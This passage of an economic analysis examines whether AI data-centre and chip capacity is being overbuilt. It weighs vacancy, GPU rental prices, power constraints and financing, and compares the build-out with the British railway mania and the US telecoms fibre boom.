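In Ireland, the electricity grid has become an obstacle to new data centres. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. Most are around Dublin, where the grid operator, EirGrid, said it didn't expect to connect new ones until about 2028. In August 2024 the local council refused Google permission for another data centre in the west of the city, citing a lack of grid capacity and too little renewable power on the site.

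In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator replaced the near-freeze on new data centres with conditions. A large new data centre must provide generators or batteries that can match its full demand, on site or nearby, and make them available to the wider grid. After an adjustment period, it must also get 80% of its yearly electricity from new Irish renewable projects. These rules address the worry about shortages better than a ban does, because new demand has to come with new supply. But they make each site more expensive, and companies that can serve Irish users from another country may build there instead.

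### What supporters say, and what the companies have pledged

Supporters point first to local tax revenue, which places such as Loudoun County, Virginia, already get from data centres. The other large benefit is construction work, so building trades unions often support projects. Each job is temporary, but a county that hosts one campus after another can offer such work for years.

Companies have also tried to address complaints about electricity bills. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and not to ask for local property-tax breaks. In March seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a pledge at the White House to supply or buy the new generating capacity they need and to pay for the related grid upgrades.

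Data centres can raise other customers' bills even when they pay for all the power they use. In the grid auction example, the data centres paid the full market price for every megawatt, and other customers still paid $10 million a day more. Only new supply arriving along with the new demand would have prevented that. The White House pledge covers generation, so it is more useful than a promise to pay only for wires, but it is voluntary, and new gas plants can take longer to build than data centres.

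State rules are firmer than company pledges. NCSL (2026), the association of state legislatures, lists laws on large power users in Maryland, Oregon, Minnesota, Utah and Idaho. States set the threshold for a large user at between 20 and 100 megawatts. Oregon's law requires long contracts and puts these customers in a separate class so that regulators can charge them for the costs they cause. A company that intends to keep its pledge loses little under such a law, and residents don't have to rely on the pledge alone.

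### What delay does to supply and to borrowers

If 30% to 50% of the projects that make up the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 are late, and those projects are of average size, about 5 to 8 gigawatts will miss the year. By Foxconn's figures, each gigawatt has to earn about $10.7 billion a year, so a one-year delay would reduce the revenue the industry needs that year by roughly $50–85 billion. That is a large reduction in what customers would have to spend, given that Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter pace. Local opposition accounts for only part of this reduction.

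The reduction may not last. Delayed projects still open eventually, and if many open together in 2028, they could cause the glut that the delays had postponed. Shortages also encourage companies that fear a long wait for power to sign leases early and for more capacity than they need. In the main North American markets, tenants had already leased 80.4% of the capacity under construction by mid-2026, up from 74.3% a year earlier, though some of that is surely real demand.

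Who loses from a delay depends mostly on when it happens. Councils usually reject rezoning requests before construction, when the developer has paid for little beyond land options, lawyers and engineers. A delay costs far more if the building is finished but its power line is not. Foxconn's one-gigawatt data centre costs $14.6 billion excluding the racks. If the developer borrowed 75% of that at 7.75%, the rate lenders charged for the Lake Mariner site in New York State, interest would be about $70 million a month.

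A delay is worse if the chips have arrived, because they and the building together have to earn about $830 million a month. A hyperscaler can often send the chips to another site, but a developer or neocloud with only one campus can't. Its lenders may also have lent against rent that starts only when the site opens.

Contracts determine who bears the cost of a delay. Meta bears that risk in Louisiana, while the developer, TeraWulf, bears it at Lake Mariner. A lender to a small developer is therefore also exposed to the utility's timetable and sometimes to the outcome of a county election.

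NEXTDC, which runs data centres in Australia, removed about A$140 million of contracts from its forecast for the 2027 financial year when the power line for its M3 site stalled, according to Second Order by TKN's *AI Data Centers Stack* (2026). The customers had signed, but the company couldn't count on their payments without electricity. Meanwhile, halls that already had power were becoming more valuable.

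Opposition has a similar effect in the United States. Each moratorium makes it harder to open a competing site nearby, which helps owners of finished data centres keep their rents up. Companies that borrowed early and are still waiting for a connection suffer most. They tend to be smaller and more indebted than the hyperscalers they hope to serve.

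## Measuring whether too much has been built

Landlords have almost no empty data-centre space, and owners of recent AI chips can rent them out for several times the break-even price. But these figures are from late 2026, and much of the money is going into capacity that will open between 2027 and 2029. Rents for Nvidia's newest chips have also started to fall. Most of the indicators are better for detecting a shortage than for predicting a glut, because they change only once new capacity has opened.

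### Vacancy and pre-leasing

The vacancy rate is the share of finished capacity that landlords have available to lease. In the main North American markets, it fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, even though capacity under construction rose by 25%, according to the property broker CBRE (Sharma, 2026, *Data center market faces all-time low vacancies despite record-breaking construction*). Data Center Frontier puts the total capacity of those markets at 10.9 gigawatts, so only about 150 megawatts was available. Atlanta's rate was 1% at the end of March (Hansen, 2026, *Georgia data centers fill up as soon as they’re built*). Worldwide, vacancy was still shrinking in November (Cawley, 2026, *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*).

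A low vacancy rate shows that tenants have signed leases, but they may not be using the space. The rate also leaves out most hyperscaler-owned buildings and the remote campuses outside the main markets. A hall leased two years before it opens never appears as vacant, even if the tenant no longer needs it.

Pre-leasing gives an earlier sign of overcapacity. Tenants had leased 80.4% of the 7,481 megawatts under construction in mid-2026, which left about 1,470 megawatts without a tenant. If all of that opened and nobody took it, the vacancy rate would rise to about 9%. So the construction under way can't create a large surplus in the rental market unless tenants abandon signed leases. CBRE earns fees from leasing, but it would struggle to inflate its figures for long because tenants can see how much space is on offer.

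### What chips rent for

Chip rents move faster than vacancy rates. The table shows prices per chip-hour for Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, and its newer Blackwell chips. The H100 figures come from Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025), SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* and 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The Blackwell figures come from 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), Parekh's *AI* (2026) and 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

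| Chip | Type of price | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | Silicon Data index | $3.06 (September 2024) to $2.36 (June 2025) |
| H100 | One-year contracts | $1.70 (October 2025) to $2.35 (March 2026) |
| H100 | Ornn index | $2.69 (August 2026) to $3.28 (September 2026) |
| B200 | Ornn index | $6.38 to $8.92 (three months to early December 2026) |
| B300 | Ornn index | down 24% (mid-October to late November 2026) |
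| B300 and GB300 | Contracts | down 10% (November 2026) |

Carmen Li, founder of the price tracker Silicon Data, describes the same turn in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, with rents for all chips falling in 2025 and on-demand rents at neoclouds then rising by 15% to 20% from January 2026. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that B200 rents without a long commitment were 28% higher in November than in May. Rents rose by 22% on 12-month contracts and by only 14% on 24-month contracts, which suggests that owners and tenants expected the shortage to ease.

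H100 rents rose in 2026 even though better chips were available, which counts against Michael Burry's view that AI chips lose their value quickly. But according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median advertised rent for the oldest chips still on the market, those from before 2020, fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026. Rents for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, though part of that rise may come from changes in which chips were on offer.

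Average prices can hide large differences between deals. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure is based on only 36 listings. The market for short rentals was also very thin for most of 2026. 华尔街见闻 explains that AI labs and hyperscalers had reserved nearly all new chips on contracts of up to five years, so a few desperate renters could push the price up.

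Rental prices also depend on the size of the cluster. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also develops AI models and rents out chips. In November it cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). That brought the price for small customers in line with what large ones such as Anthropic and Google pay. Musk said rents were falling for clusters of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer but still rising for some tightly connected clusters, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports.

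### Rents compared with costs

Falling rents hurt a chip's owner only if they approach the chip's hourly cost. The calculation that gave a break-even price of $4.80 an hour for Foxconn's Vera Rubin chips gives about $2.10 for the Blackwell chips in Bernstein's cheaper GB200 racks, assuming a five-year life and full use. A B200 rents for $8.92 an hour, more than four times that, so the rent could halve and still leave a healthy profit. 中财网 reports that cloud companies can recover the price of the chips in about nine months.

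Most owners earn less than $8.92 because they signed long contracts when rents were lower. The comparison is also too favourable to chips that haven't been installed yet, because today's rents are a poor guide to what those chips will earn on average. A Vera Rubin chip that enters service in late 2027 needs to earn an average of $4.80 until 2032, by which time it will be competing with several newer generations.

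### Whether the chips are busy

Companies use "utilisation" to mean at least three things. Oracle's figure of 97.9% for the summer of 2026 is the share of its GPUs in use. A cloud company may count a chip as in use because a customer has rented it, even if the customer is running nothing on it. Engineers often use a stricter measure, the share of a chip's theoretical computing power that goes into useful work. Meta achieved 38% to 43% on that measure when it trained its Llama 3 model, which was a good result for a run of that size.

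A customer can therefore be renting chips it doesn't need. Brokers say some AI start-ups are quietly trying to sublet chips they have rented, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. An owner can also keep utilisation high by lowering rents or giving idle chips to its own researchers. High utilisation is good evidence of scarcity only when rents are also high.

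### Chips that are waiting for power

In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could end up storing chips because it had nowhere to plug them in. No company publishes a regular count of these chips, but shipment forecasts suggest that there could soon be many more. According to Parekh, JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. If each needs 1.5 kilowatts, about half of Oracle's average per GPU, the 2027 chips would need 35 gigawatts. Some will replace older chips and use the power that those chips used. But Sightline listed only 16 gigawatts of projects due in the United States in 2026, many of them likely to be late.

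The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports that some servers have gone unsold. Unsold or unplugged chips are a sign of overcapacity for Nvidia, but they show that there is too much computing only if they have power. Without it, customers can't use those chips and have to keep renting the ones already running, so for the owner of a powered site, idle chips may be a sign that computing is scarce.

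### Dropped leases, announcements and projects without tenants

Anthropic does not plan to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, an older type of chip. SpaceX is offering them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate, according to Parekh. This might mean that Anthropic needs less computing, or equally that it now has newer chips under cheaper contracts, having paid heavily for capacity at short notice in the third quarter. Because the decision reflects only one tenant's plans, the rent that the next tenant pays is better evidence about the market.

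Announced capacity is the least reliable indicator, because developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project and build where they get it first. In late 2025 the operator of the main Texas grid had requests from large customers for more than 200 gigawatts, over twice the state's record demand. Completed capacity is a much better measure, but it is known too late to serve as a warning.

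A project without a tenant is speculative, and too many such projects have caused gluts in other kinds of property. Lenders have so far limited speculative data centres. Most banks still rely on a tenant or guarantor with an investment-grade rating, according to a SemiAnalysis article on GPU loans. SpaceX is an exception because it can pay for its own buildings. It is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity for short rentals, assuming that customers will come, according to 华尔街见闻. The hyperscalers' own data centres are also partly speculative. Meta has no outside tenant for most of its computing, so a wrong forecast of demand there would not appear in a vacancy rate.

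### Supply growth against use

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs grew faster, rising by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026 to roughly 800,000 chips, and the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

Capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, or about 46% a quarter. Epoch AI, which counts all the chips sold to date, attributes much of the rise to newer chips being better at this work and expects growth to slow. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew by about 48% in the third quarter, so customers' spending kept pace with capacity. Because prices fell, the amount of work they bought must have grown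 faster.

Growth in spending seems to have slowed since then. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $80 billion a year in October, and OpenAI's stayed at about $50 billion through November. The combined $130 billion is about 20% above the third-quarter average, which suggests growth of roughly 25% a quarter. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports a similar slowdown among business customers. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, which handles company spending, finds that the firms using AI most are slowing their spending fastest, because cheaper models can do much of their work. Ramp's customers may not be typical, but the finding matters because heavy users were expected to use much of the new capacity.

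The memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At $1 an hour per agent, keeping even 33 million of them busy all year would cost customers $290 billion, more than twice what Anthropic and OpenAI now earn from all their products.

### Three alarms in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for R1's underlying model at about $5.6 million. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value, as investors concluded that labs would need far fewer chips. But by the third quarter, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were spending 89% more than a year earlier. The $5.6 million had left out DeepSeek's research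 and failed experiments, and cheaper models also attracted more users.

Chip rents fell for much of 2025. Anyone who checked them that summer would have thought the warnings of overbuilding were right, but rents recovered within a year. A few months of falling rents are therefore weak evidence of a lasting glut, particularly when a new generation of chips is arriving.

The next alarm came in February 2025, when analysts at TD Cowen, an investment bank, reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts. A month later they wrote that over six months it had abandoned projects totalling 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe, which they attributed to an oversupply relative to Microsoft's demand forecast. They also reported that Google and Meta had taken some of the capacity. By October 2025 Microsoft was short of computing capacity, expected to stay short until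 at least mid-2026, and was renting from neoclouds. The cancellations reflected Microsoft's own plans, including how much work it expected to do for OpenAI, rather than a general surplus.

Concern about overbuilding was better founded in China. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. Local governments and companies with little experience had rushed to build. Many had chosen remote sites with cheap power and had planned for training models, while customers increasingly wanted to run them. In July Reuters reported utilisation of 20% to 30% and more than 100 cancelled projects in 18 months. It also described a government plan for a national network to sell the spare capacity.

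Parekh recounts that Chinese AI companies were meanwhile renting advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, until new American rules blocked this in late 2026. A national total would not have shown that China had a shortage of suitable computing capacity alongside a surplus of unsuitable capacity. American builders mostly have better chips and more experienced customers, but Musk's remark about small clusters suggests that a similar split could develop in the United States.

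### The case that a glut is forming

The best argument that a glut is coming concerns 2027. 华尔街见闻, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists three new sources of short-term capacity. Nvidia is working with smaller cloud companies to bring more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for rentals of one to three years. SpaceX is building its 3 gigawatts. The new export rules have left about 300 megawatts, previously rented to foreign customers, without tenants. Customers can already reserve as many as 20,000 GB300 chips for February 2027, after a year in which such deals were almost impossible.

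Customers' spending is slowing as this capacity arrives. Tenants are subletting, and 中财网 reports slower growth in the amount of text models process. It also puts Nvidia's guarantees for its cloud customers at up to $118 billion, so some of the demand for Nvidia's chips depends on its own support.

Parekh, who writes a technology newsletter, calls SpaceX's price cut the first warning sign in the chip-rental market. Several of the most vocal pessimists could profit from their position. Burry has bet on falling share prices, and Zitron's *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (2026) advertises a $70-a-year newsletter on the finances of what he calls the AI bubble. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, and the figures from SemiAnalysis and Ramp don't depend on them.

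### The case that computing is still scarce

SemiAnalysis doesn't think demand has weakened. It attributes November's 10% price fall to the market working again after a year in which hardly anyone could get a rental contract shorter than three years. New labs that had been shut out can now get chips, and more deals are taking place at the lower price. The rest of the data fits this explanation well. B200 rents slipped from their November peak but were still about 40% higher in early December than three months before. A glut would also normally lower rents for older chips first, yet H100 rents had been rising in September.

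Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who both profit from high rents, also say that computing is scarce. Musk's claim is more convincing because he is trying to rent computing as well as renting it out. He wants GB300s for SpaceX's Grok models so that its Colossus 2 data centre can concentrate on training, and he will accept only chips that already have power. SemiAnalysis sells price data to the industry and its investors, who would pay for bad news as readily as for good.

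The evidence up to early December indicates that computing capacity is still scarce, though less so than in October. The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly a forecast and the second mostly describes the present.

### Why full data centres don't settle the question

A data centre can be full because investors are paying for the work, and its chips can look fully used until that funding stops. OpenAI's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter equals about $44 billion a year, enough to rent about 4 gigawatts of computing capacity on Foxconn's figures. If investors stopped covering the loss and OpenAI eliminated it entirely by renting less computing, it would give up those 4 gigawatts, more than 25 times the capacity that was vacant in the main North American markets in mid-2026. That is an upper limit, because OpenAI would cut other costs too.

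Labs may also be charging too little for their services. Parekh reports that from late August to late November B200 rents rose by 48% while Anthropic's prices per token fell by 49%. A lab renting chips at those rates would need nearly three times as much paid work from each chip to keep the same margin. Better software can provide some of that increase. Phillips's description of the industry's costs as "underwater", meaning above what customers pay, is fair for OpenAI but too sweeping for the whole industry, because Anthropic made an adjusted profit in the third quarter and rents most of its chips under older contracts.

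Capacity that is fully rented now may not stay rented either. From December 2026 Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, according to IT之家. That is well above the $1.25 billion a month in the contract described earlier, presumably because Anthropic has since rented more. After early 2027 it can cancel on 90 days' notice. Its executives have told analysts that the arrangement won't last beyond the middle of the year, while Musk says that Anthropic will probably rent more. Anthropic provided almost a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

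The capacity still to come is much larger than what is full today, so today's vacancy rate can't show whether customers will spend enough to support it. Analysts expect the five largest spenders to invest about $3.4 trillion from 2027 to 2029. If four-fifths of that goes on AI data centres at Foxconn's price, it will buy about 58 gigawatts, which will have to earn roughly $620 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 and OpenAI's for 2030 add up to about $550 billion, and the labs also have to pay their staff out of that. Other customers, such as companies that use AI through Microsoft's software or Meta's advertising, would have to provide the rest.

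### Readings that would tell the two cases apart

Some of the thresholds in this table are rough, and no single reading would be enough.

| Indicator | If a glut is forming | If computing is still scarce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rents on one- and two-year contracts | Fall for old and new chips together, towards break-even | Fall as new supply arrives, then settle well above break-even |
| Idle chips | Have power but no customers | Are waiting for power |
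| Dropped leases | Stay empty or refill at a much lower rent | Go quickly to another tenant at a similar rent |
| Vacancy in the main markets | Rises towards 9% or beyond | Stays in low single digits as record construction opens |
| Customers' spending | Grows more slowly than capacity for several quarters | Keeps up with capacity |
| The labs' computing bills | Investors pay a growing share | Customers pay a growing share |

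The last two rows matter most for capacity due in 2027 to 2029, because the others could all look healthy while investors were still covering the costs. The first useful test will come early in 2027, when SpaceX needs new tenants for its 50,000 H200s. If it gets close to its asking price of $5 an hour for chips that are two generations old, there is little sign of a glut. If it has to accept $2 or $3, owners of newer chips will have reason to worry about their earnings in 2030.

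## How earlier infrastructure booms ended

Investors in the British railway mania of the 1840s and the US telecoms boom of the late 1990s were right about the technology. Britain eventually built about as much railway as enthusiasts had hoped for, and internet traffic kept doubling. Most investors still did badly because revenue grew too slowly to cover the cost of construction. The owners of AI data centres are richer than those in either earlier boom, and much more of their capacity is in use than was the case with the fibre networks. But their most expensive asset, the chips, loses its value far sooner than railways or fibre did.

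### The forecast behind the fibre boom

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let local, long-distance and cable companies enter each other's markets, and many firms began building national networks. They often relied on a claim, repeated in a 1998 US Commerce Department report, that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days. According to Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*, which summarises an MSNBC story, this belief led more than a dozen companies to build expensive networks.

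In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, then a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, estimated that internet traffic was growing about 100% a year. Traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold. The faster rate had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, so the forecasters who used it were extending a short burst of growth.

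The 100-day figure came from UUNET, an internet carrier owned by WorldCom. In *Re*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) points out that for most of the period UUNET's executives were describing their own network's capacity, not traffic. Other companies mistook one supplier's building programme for a measure of demand.

### Money, fibre and Lucent's loans

US investment in communications equipment, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $62 billion in 1996 to more than $135 billion in 2000. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) puts the cost of new long-distance fibre networks alone on the order of $100 billion. Much of the money was borrowed, and by 2002 the industry owed nearly $1 trillion.

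Estimates from 2001 put the share of long-distance fibre capacity in use at roughly 3% to 5%. This figure overstates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the fibre laid in it, so companies sensibly laid spare strands, and better lasers kept raising the amount of data each strand could carry. The real waste was the duplicate trenches that so many companies dug between the same cities.

A network with 5% of its capacity in use takes more than four years to fill if traffic doubles every year. At the traffic growth rate the builders expected, it would have taken 14 months. Odlyzko told the industry at the time, in *Internet growth myths*, that the glut would take a long time to absorb.

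The equipment market showed few signs of a glut. In 2000 the glass maker Corning had sold its fibre output well into the following year. The shortage was real, but the buyers were companies building networks. Today's shortage of AI chips is somewhat better evidence of demand, because customers are using the chips already installed.

Lucent, the equipment maker that AT&T had spun off in 1996, financed some of this demand. New carriers often couldn't borrow enough to buy its products, so Lucent lent them the money or guaranteed their loans. By September 2000 these commitments totaled about $8 billion, more than a quarter of its annual sales. One of the largest was a credit line of up to $2 billion for Winstar, a start-up that connected office buildings by rooftop radio. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more.

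Over the next two years Lucent set aside roughly $3.5 billion for bad debts and failed customer loans. Lost sales hurt it more. Annual revenue from its remaining businesses fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to $12 billion in 2002, as carriers that had never borrowed from Lucent also stopped buying. A chip maker that refused to finance any of its customers could still lose sales in the same way.

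### Falling prices and the big failures

The price of leasing capacity on busy long-distance fibre routes fell by around 90% between 2000 and 2002. Carrying more data on a cable already in the ground costs little, so an owner with idle fibre gains from leasing it at almost any price. Competition pushed prices far below what owners needed to pay their lenders, even though traffic kept doubling.

Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network of undersea and land cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. It had swapped capacity with other carriers, including Qwest, in deals that let both sides report sales although little or no cash changed hands. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion of debt, in what was then the largest US bankruptcy. It had signed long leases on other companies' lines because it expected rapid growth, and it couldn't get out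 of them when the growth didn't come. Its managers hid much of the cost by recording it as investment, in a fraud that eventually came to about $11 billion.

WorldCom's bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar, mostly in new bonds and shares. Global Crossing's creditors recovered roughly $660 million, or 5 cents on the dollar. They received about $300 million in cash, $200 million in notes and 38.5% of the reorganised company. Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought the other 61.5% for $250 million, which valued all the shares at about $407 million. WorldCom had millions of telephone customers, while Global Crossing had too few customers to fill its cables. AI lenders should probably worry more about who rents the data centres than about what the equipment cost.

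Other companies took over the cables. Level 3, another network company, bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion including debt, and Verizon bought WorldCom's successor. VSNL, part of India's Tata group, paid $130 million for an undersea network that had cost the conglomerate Tyco roughly $3 billion. Buyers who paid so little could sell capacity cheaply at a profit, which helped Indian outsourcing firms and, from the mid-2000s, online video.

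### The railway mania

The railway mania was much larger for its time. Odlyzko puts total spending over about five years at the equivalent of $4–5 trillion in the modern US economy. Britain had about 2,000 miles of line in service at the start of the mania, and Parliament approved another 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Spending peaked in 1847 at £44 million, almost as much as the national government's whole budget.

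Nearly all the money came from individuals, who bought part-paid shares. In 1845 an investor with £200 could put down 10% on £2,000 of railway shares and owe the other £1,800, which the companies collected over the next few years in instalments, known as calls, as they built their lines. Many investors had to sell other shares to pay the calls, which pushed prices down.

Shareholders kept paying partly because stopping would have been worse. Suppose a railway line costs £100 and will earn only £3 a year. That is a poor investment at the start, but once shareholders have spent £60, the last £40 buys the whole £3, a return of 7.5%. Odlyzko finds that this reasoning kept construction going in 1850, after confidence had collapsed. Investors also blamed the fall in share prices on the calls for further payments, which sceptics had warned would push prices down, and so gave little thought to whether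 the finished lines would have enough passengers and freight.

Railway revenue fell far short of investors' plans, which implied growth from £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by the early 1850s. It reached only £15 million in 1852. If running costs took about half of that, the owners earned around 3% on some £250 million of capital, no more than government bonds paid. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Charlotte Brontë's shares, which had risen from £50 to £120, dropped to £20. Odlyzko calls the episode a collective hallucination, because investors could have seen from public traffic figures that the expected revenue was out of reach. Other economists dispute that, since share prices moved broadly in line with dividends.

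Britain kept its railways after the boom ended, and by 1852 companies had built about 60% of the planned mileage. The network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, which was within the range that enthusiasts had wanted it to reach by 1851. One satire of 1845 mocked a railway through an empty Scottish valley. Some readers took the valley to be Strathfillan, which had two railways by 1894. Contemporaries and later observers considered the system inefficient, but Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced a worse one.

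### How the AI build-out compares

| | British railways, 1840s | US telecoms, 1996–2002 | AI data centres, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size at the peak or now | about 7% of GDP (1847) | IT investment up by about 2% of GDP | probably 1.5% to 2% of US GDP |
| Main source of money | individual shareholders | debt and new shares | companies' own cash, with debt growing fast |
| Typical builder | new company with no other income | indebted new carrier | profitable hyperscaler |
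| Capacity in use | lines open, but revenue a quarter of what investors hoped | roughly 3% to 5% of long-distance fibre capacity | nearly all finished capacity |
| Life of the main asset | decades | decades | about three to six years |

*Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), puts US spending on data centres and chip factories at about 1% of GDP in mid-2025. That was half the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom, and less than a fifth of Japan's property boom in the 1980s or Australia's later mining boom. The four largest spenders have since raised their capital expenditure by 84% in a year. If all US spending on data centres and chip factories grew as fast, it would now be about 1.7% of GDP, but this is an estimate, and some of the four companies' spending is abroad.

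Debt finances a smaller share of the AI build-out than it did of the telecoms boom. Hyperscalers had sold $229 billion of bonds by late November, equal to about 28% of the five largest spenders' planned spending for 2026. The true share is higher because this figure excludes borrowing by developers and special purpose vehicles.

The clearest difference is the strength of the borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues show that the five big AI spenders had long operated with much less debt than other US companies. Most of the new carriers had no profitable business to fall back on, whereas Alphabet has its advertising income. But this comparison covers only the biggest spenders. CoreWeave, OpenAI and the smaller developers look more like the carriers of 1999.

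The AI build-out also looks much better than fibre did in 2000 on capacity in use, because customers are using almost all of the AI capacity that is open. But investors' money pays for part of that use, and most of the capacity that AI companies have ordered isn't open yet.

AI companies' take-or-pay contracts work much like the calls for further payment on railway shares. However, AI builders can cut their spending more easily. A half-built railway earned nothing, so its owners had to spend the rest of the money. A data-centre owner buys the chips last, and they make up 69% of the cost on Foxconn's figures. A company that loses confidence after finishing the building can therefore still avoid most of the spending, unless it has already committed to buying the chips.

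### What the central banks said in November 2026

The Federal Reserve's report compares the AI boom with telecoms and concludes that the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s cycle, according to 樊志菁's summary. It adds that, at least until this year, the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had reduced their need to borrow for investment on this scale. The main reason to expect a milder ending has therefore been getting weaker. In the Fed's autumn survey of 23 financial firms and advisers, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring, Lichtenberg reports.

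The European Central Bank was more worried about the debt itself. It wrote that the rapid move to borrowing "invokes historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Its staff list several concerns, which are obligations that work like debt but don't appear as debt, circular revenue, credit ratings that investors may not believe, loans that outlast the assets they paid for, and borrowing outside the banks. They count more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, including Anthropic. If earnings disappoint, they expect the debt behind the build-out to appear gradually on the companies' balance sheets.

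Lichtenberg compares the movement of data-centre leases onto balance sheets to Citigroup's decision in December 2007 to take $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles onto its own books. But Citigroup was trying to prevent downgrades and forced sales of the assets, while most data-centre leases will be added gradually over several years as buildings open. The telecoms bust is the better guide to what might happen to demand and prices, and the subprime crisis is the better guide to how hard it could be to find out who bears the losses.

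The ECB also warned that a wave of large stock-market listings could be a sign of late-cycle exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). ECB staff had earlier looked at railways, electricity and radio, and the internet, and concluded that a correction was likely, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

Lists of past booms tend to include the ones people remember for crashing. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes a British railway mania in the 1830s that was wildly speculative and still made money for its investors. Its success encouraged them to expect the same in the 1840s. A boom of this size can therefore end without losses, but a profitable boom doesn't show that the next one will pay off.

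### Whether a bust would leave useful assets

The telecoms and railway busts left useful fibre and track behind, but these benefited customers and later owners rather than the people who had paid for construction. The benefits also came slowly. Online video took off several years after the telecoms crash, and railway revenue took decades after the mania to pass the £60 million that investors had hoped for. The fibre and track remained usable in the meantime.

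Chips lose value too quickly to sit idle for that long. Suppose Foxconn's $47 billion data centre stood unused for four years, about as long as the fibre glut would have taken to clear. If the chips lost 20% to 35% of their value each year, the original $32.4 billion of chips would be worth between $6 billion and $13 billion. The other $14.6 billion of buildings and equipment, with a 20-year life, would have lost only about $3 billion. The total loss would be roughly half to two-thirds of the original investment, before counting any fall in prices caused by the glut itself.

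A shorter glut would do much less damage. If half of all AI capacity were idle and use grew by 25% a quarter, about the recent growth rate of spending on the two largest labs, customers would fill the idle half in a little over nine months. If use grew by 25% a year, it would take about three years, half the life of a six-year chip. Both figures assume that nobody adds capacity in the meantime. During the glut, start-ups and universities could rent computing very cheaply, but they would have only a few years to find uses for it, while the buyers of bankrupt fibre networks had decades.

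The power connection is probably the part of a data centre most like a railway's right of way, because it lasts for decades and doesn't depend on which chips are in the building. The shell and cooling equipment may not suit newer racks. If AI companies no longer wanted the power, a connection near a large city would have many other possible users, including factories and ordinary cloud services, but a gigawatt connection in a remote county might have none.

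## How a correction would spread through companies and lenders

When a data centre fails, its owners lose money first and its lenders next, unless a richer company has promised to cover the loss. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could take very large losses and still repay their debts, but many neoclouds and developers could not. Several of the investment firms that lend in this market already limit how much their investors can withdraw. How far the damage spread would depend mostly on whether spending slowed over several years or lenders pulled back within weeks.

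### What could start a correction

Each trigger in the table has already occurred in a milder form. *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026) describes the rise in French bond yields and the losses at Situational Awareness, a US hedge fund that had borrowed to bet on AI. *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks* (The New Arab) lists the firms that limited withdrawals.

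| Trigger | Who it would hit first | Milder version so far |
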